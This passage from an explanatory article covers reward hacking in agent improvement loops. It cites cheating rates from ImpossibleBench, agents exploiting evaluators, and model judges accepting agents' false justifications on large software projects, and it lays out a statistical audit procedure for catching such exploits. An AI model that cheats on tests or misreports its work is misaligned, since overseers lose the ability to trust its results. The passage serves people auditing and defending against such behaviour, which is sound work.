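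The value of an exit depends on how many tasks are impossible. Suppose 5 in 100 tasks are impossible, and the exit lowers the rate of cheating on them from 54% to 9%. The exit then prevents about two cases of cheating. If the agent also gives up on 3% of the other 95 tasks, the user loses about three tasks that the agent might have solved. Zhong and colleagues report that the loss on their original tasks was relatively small, but a user who rarely sets impossible tasks may gain little.

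The loop can also cancel the benefit if the evaluator gives an honest report of an impossible task the same 0 as a failed attempt. A reflecting agent will then treat the report as a mistake to correct, and best-of-N will prefer any attempt that cheats successfully. The scaffold should therefore stop when it receives such a report and pass it to a person. Limiting retries may also help. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the models' average success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised their average cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

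### Auditing the reward signal

To find out whether the loop's score still means the same thing, a developer can have people check attempts that the evaluator accepted:

1. Write down what counts as a wrong result before looking at any attempts.
2. Draw a random sample of accepted attempts from early in the loop and another from late in the loop.
3. Mix the two samples and hide the stage and the score from the people who label them.
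4. Compare the share of wrong attempts in each sample.

As an invented example, suppose 5 of 100 early attempts and 20 of 100 late ones are wrong. The rise is 15 percentage points. With p₁ and p₂ as the two shares and n as the size of each sample, the usual approximate 95% interval is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which gives 15 ± 9, or roughly 6 to 24 points. The evaluator's approval has almost certainly become less reliable, though the size of the change is uncertain. With 20 attempts in each sample, as in METR's comparison, 1 wrong attempt early and 4 late would give the same 15 points. The interval would run from about −5 to 35, and the audit would settle nothing.

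A rise does not prove that the agent has learned to exploit the evaluator. Harder tasks also cause a rise, even if the evaluator has not changed, as in the earlier example of an agent that retried until its evaluator accepted. For an agent with a memory bank or rewritten instructions, the developer can save an early version and run it and the current version on the same new tasks. For an agent that retries, late acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, so the developer should compare tasks of similar difficulty. Reading the wrong attempts also helps distinguish ordinary errors from exploits.

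The agent may still have become more useful. Suppose the evaluator accepted results on 40 of 100 tasks early on and 80 of 100 later. At the error rates above, right results rose from 38 to 64, an increase of 26, and hidden errors (wrong results that the user received as right) rose from 2 to 16, an increase of 14. The early version was better if one hidden error does more harm than about two right results do good. This decision requires the audit, because the loop's own score doesn't separate right results from hidden errors.

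### Keeping the audit labels out of the loop, and paying for them

Once the labels influence the agent, they become part of the reward signal, and the loop can optimise against them too. This can happen even if the agent never sees them. For example, if a developer audits 20 versions with 100 labels each and keeps the one with the best result, that version will appear to be wrong in only about 13% of accepted attempts by chance, even if the true rate for every version is 20%. The same problem arises if the developer uses the labels to adjust a model judge and then cites them as evidence that the judge has improved.

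If an audit reveals a gap in the tests, the developer should close it, move the audit's labels into the development set, and draw a new sample for the next audit. Each set of labels can then serve as independent evidence only once, so every audit needs new labels.

Labelling mostly takes people's time. If each attempt takes 15 minutes to check, 200 labels take 50 hours, and having a second person check a fifth of them adds 10 more. About 70 labels from each stage give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%, but the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires about 430 from each. According to METR, some hacks are easy to recognise because the model describes them, while others require knowledge of the task and a careful reading of the code. A person in a hurry may accept the same exploit that fooled the evaluator.

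Model judges are cheaper, but they may miss the change the audit is meant to detect. They worked well on clear cases in *EvilGenie*. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large software projects, where they sometimes accepted agents' false justifications. Suppose a judge catches 88% of the simple errors in the early sample and half of the subtler ones in the late sample. The true rise from 5% to 20% would then look like a rise from 4.4% to 10%, and with 100 attempts in each sample, the 95% interval for the increase would include zero.

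A compromise is to have software flag suspicious attempts and have people check all of those and a random sample of the rest. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found that the software had wrongly flagged 3 and missed none. But with a sample of only 50, up to about 7% of unflagged runs could still have contained exploits. Since more than nine runs in ten were unflagged, undetected exploits could have been as common as detected ones. The unflagged sample therefore needs to be large, even though nearly every check in it will find nothing wrong.
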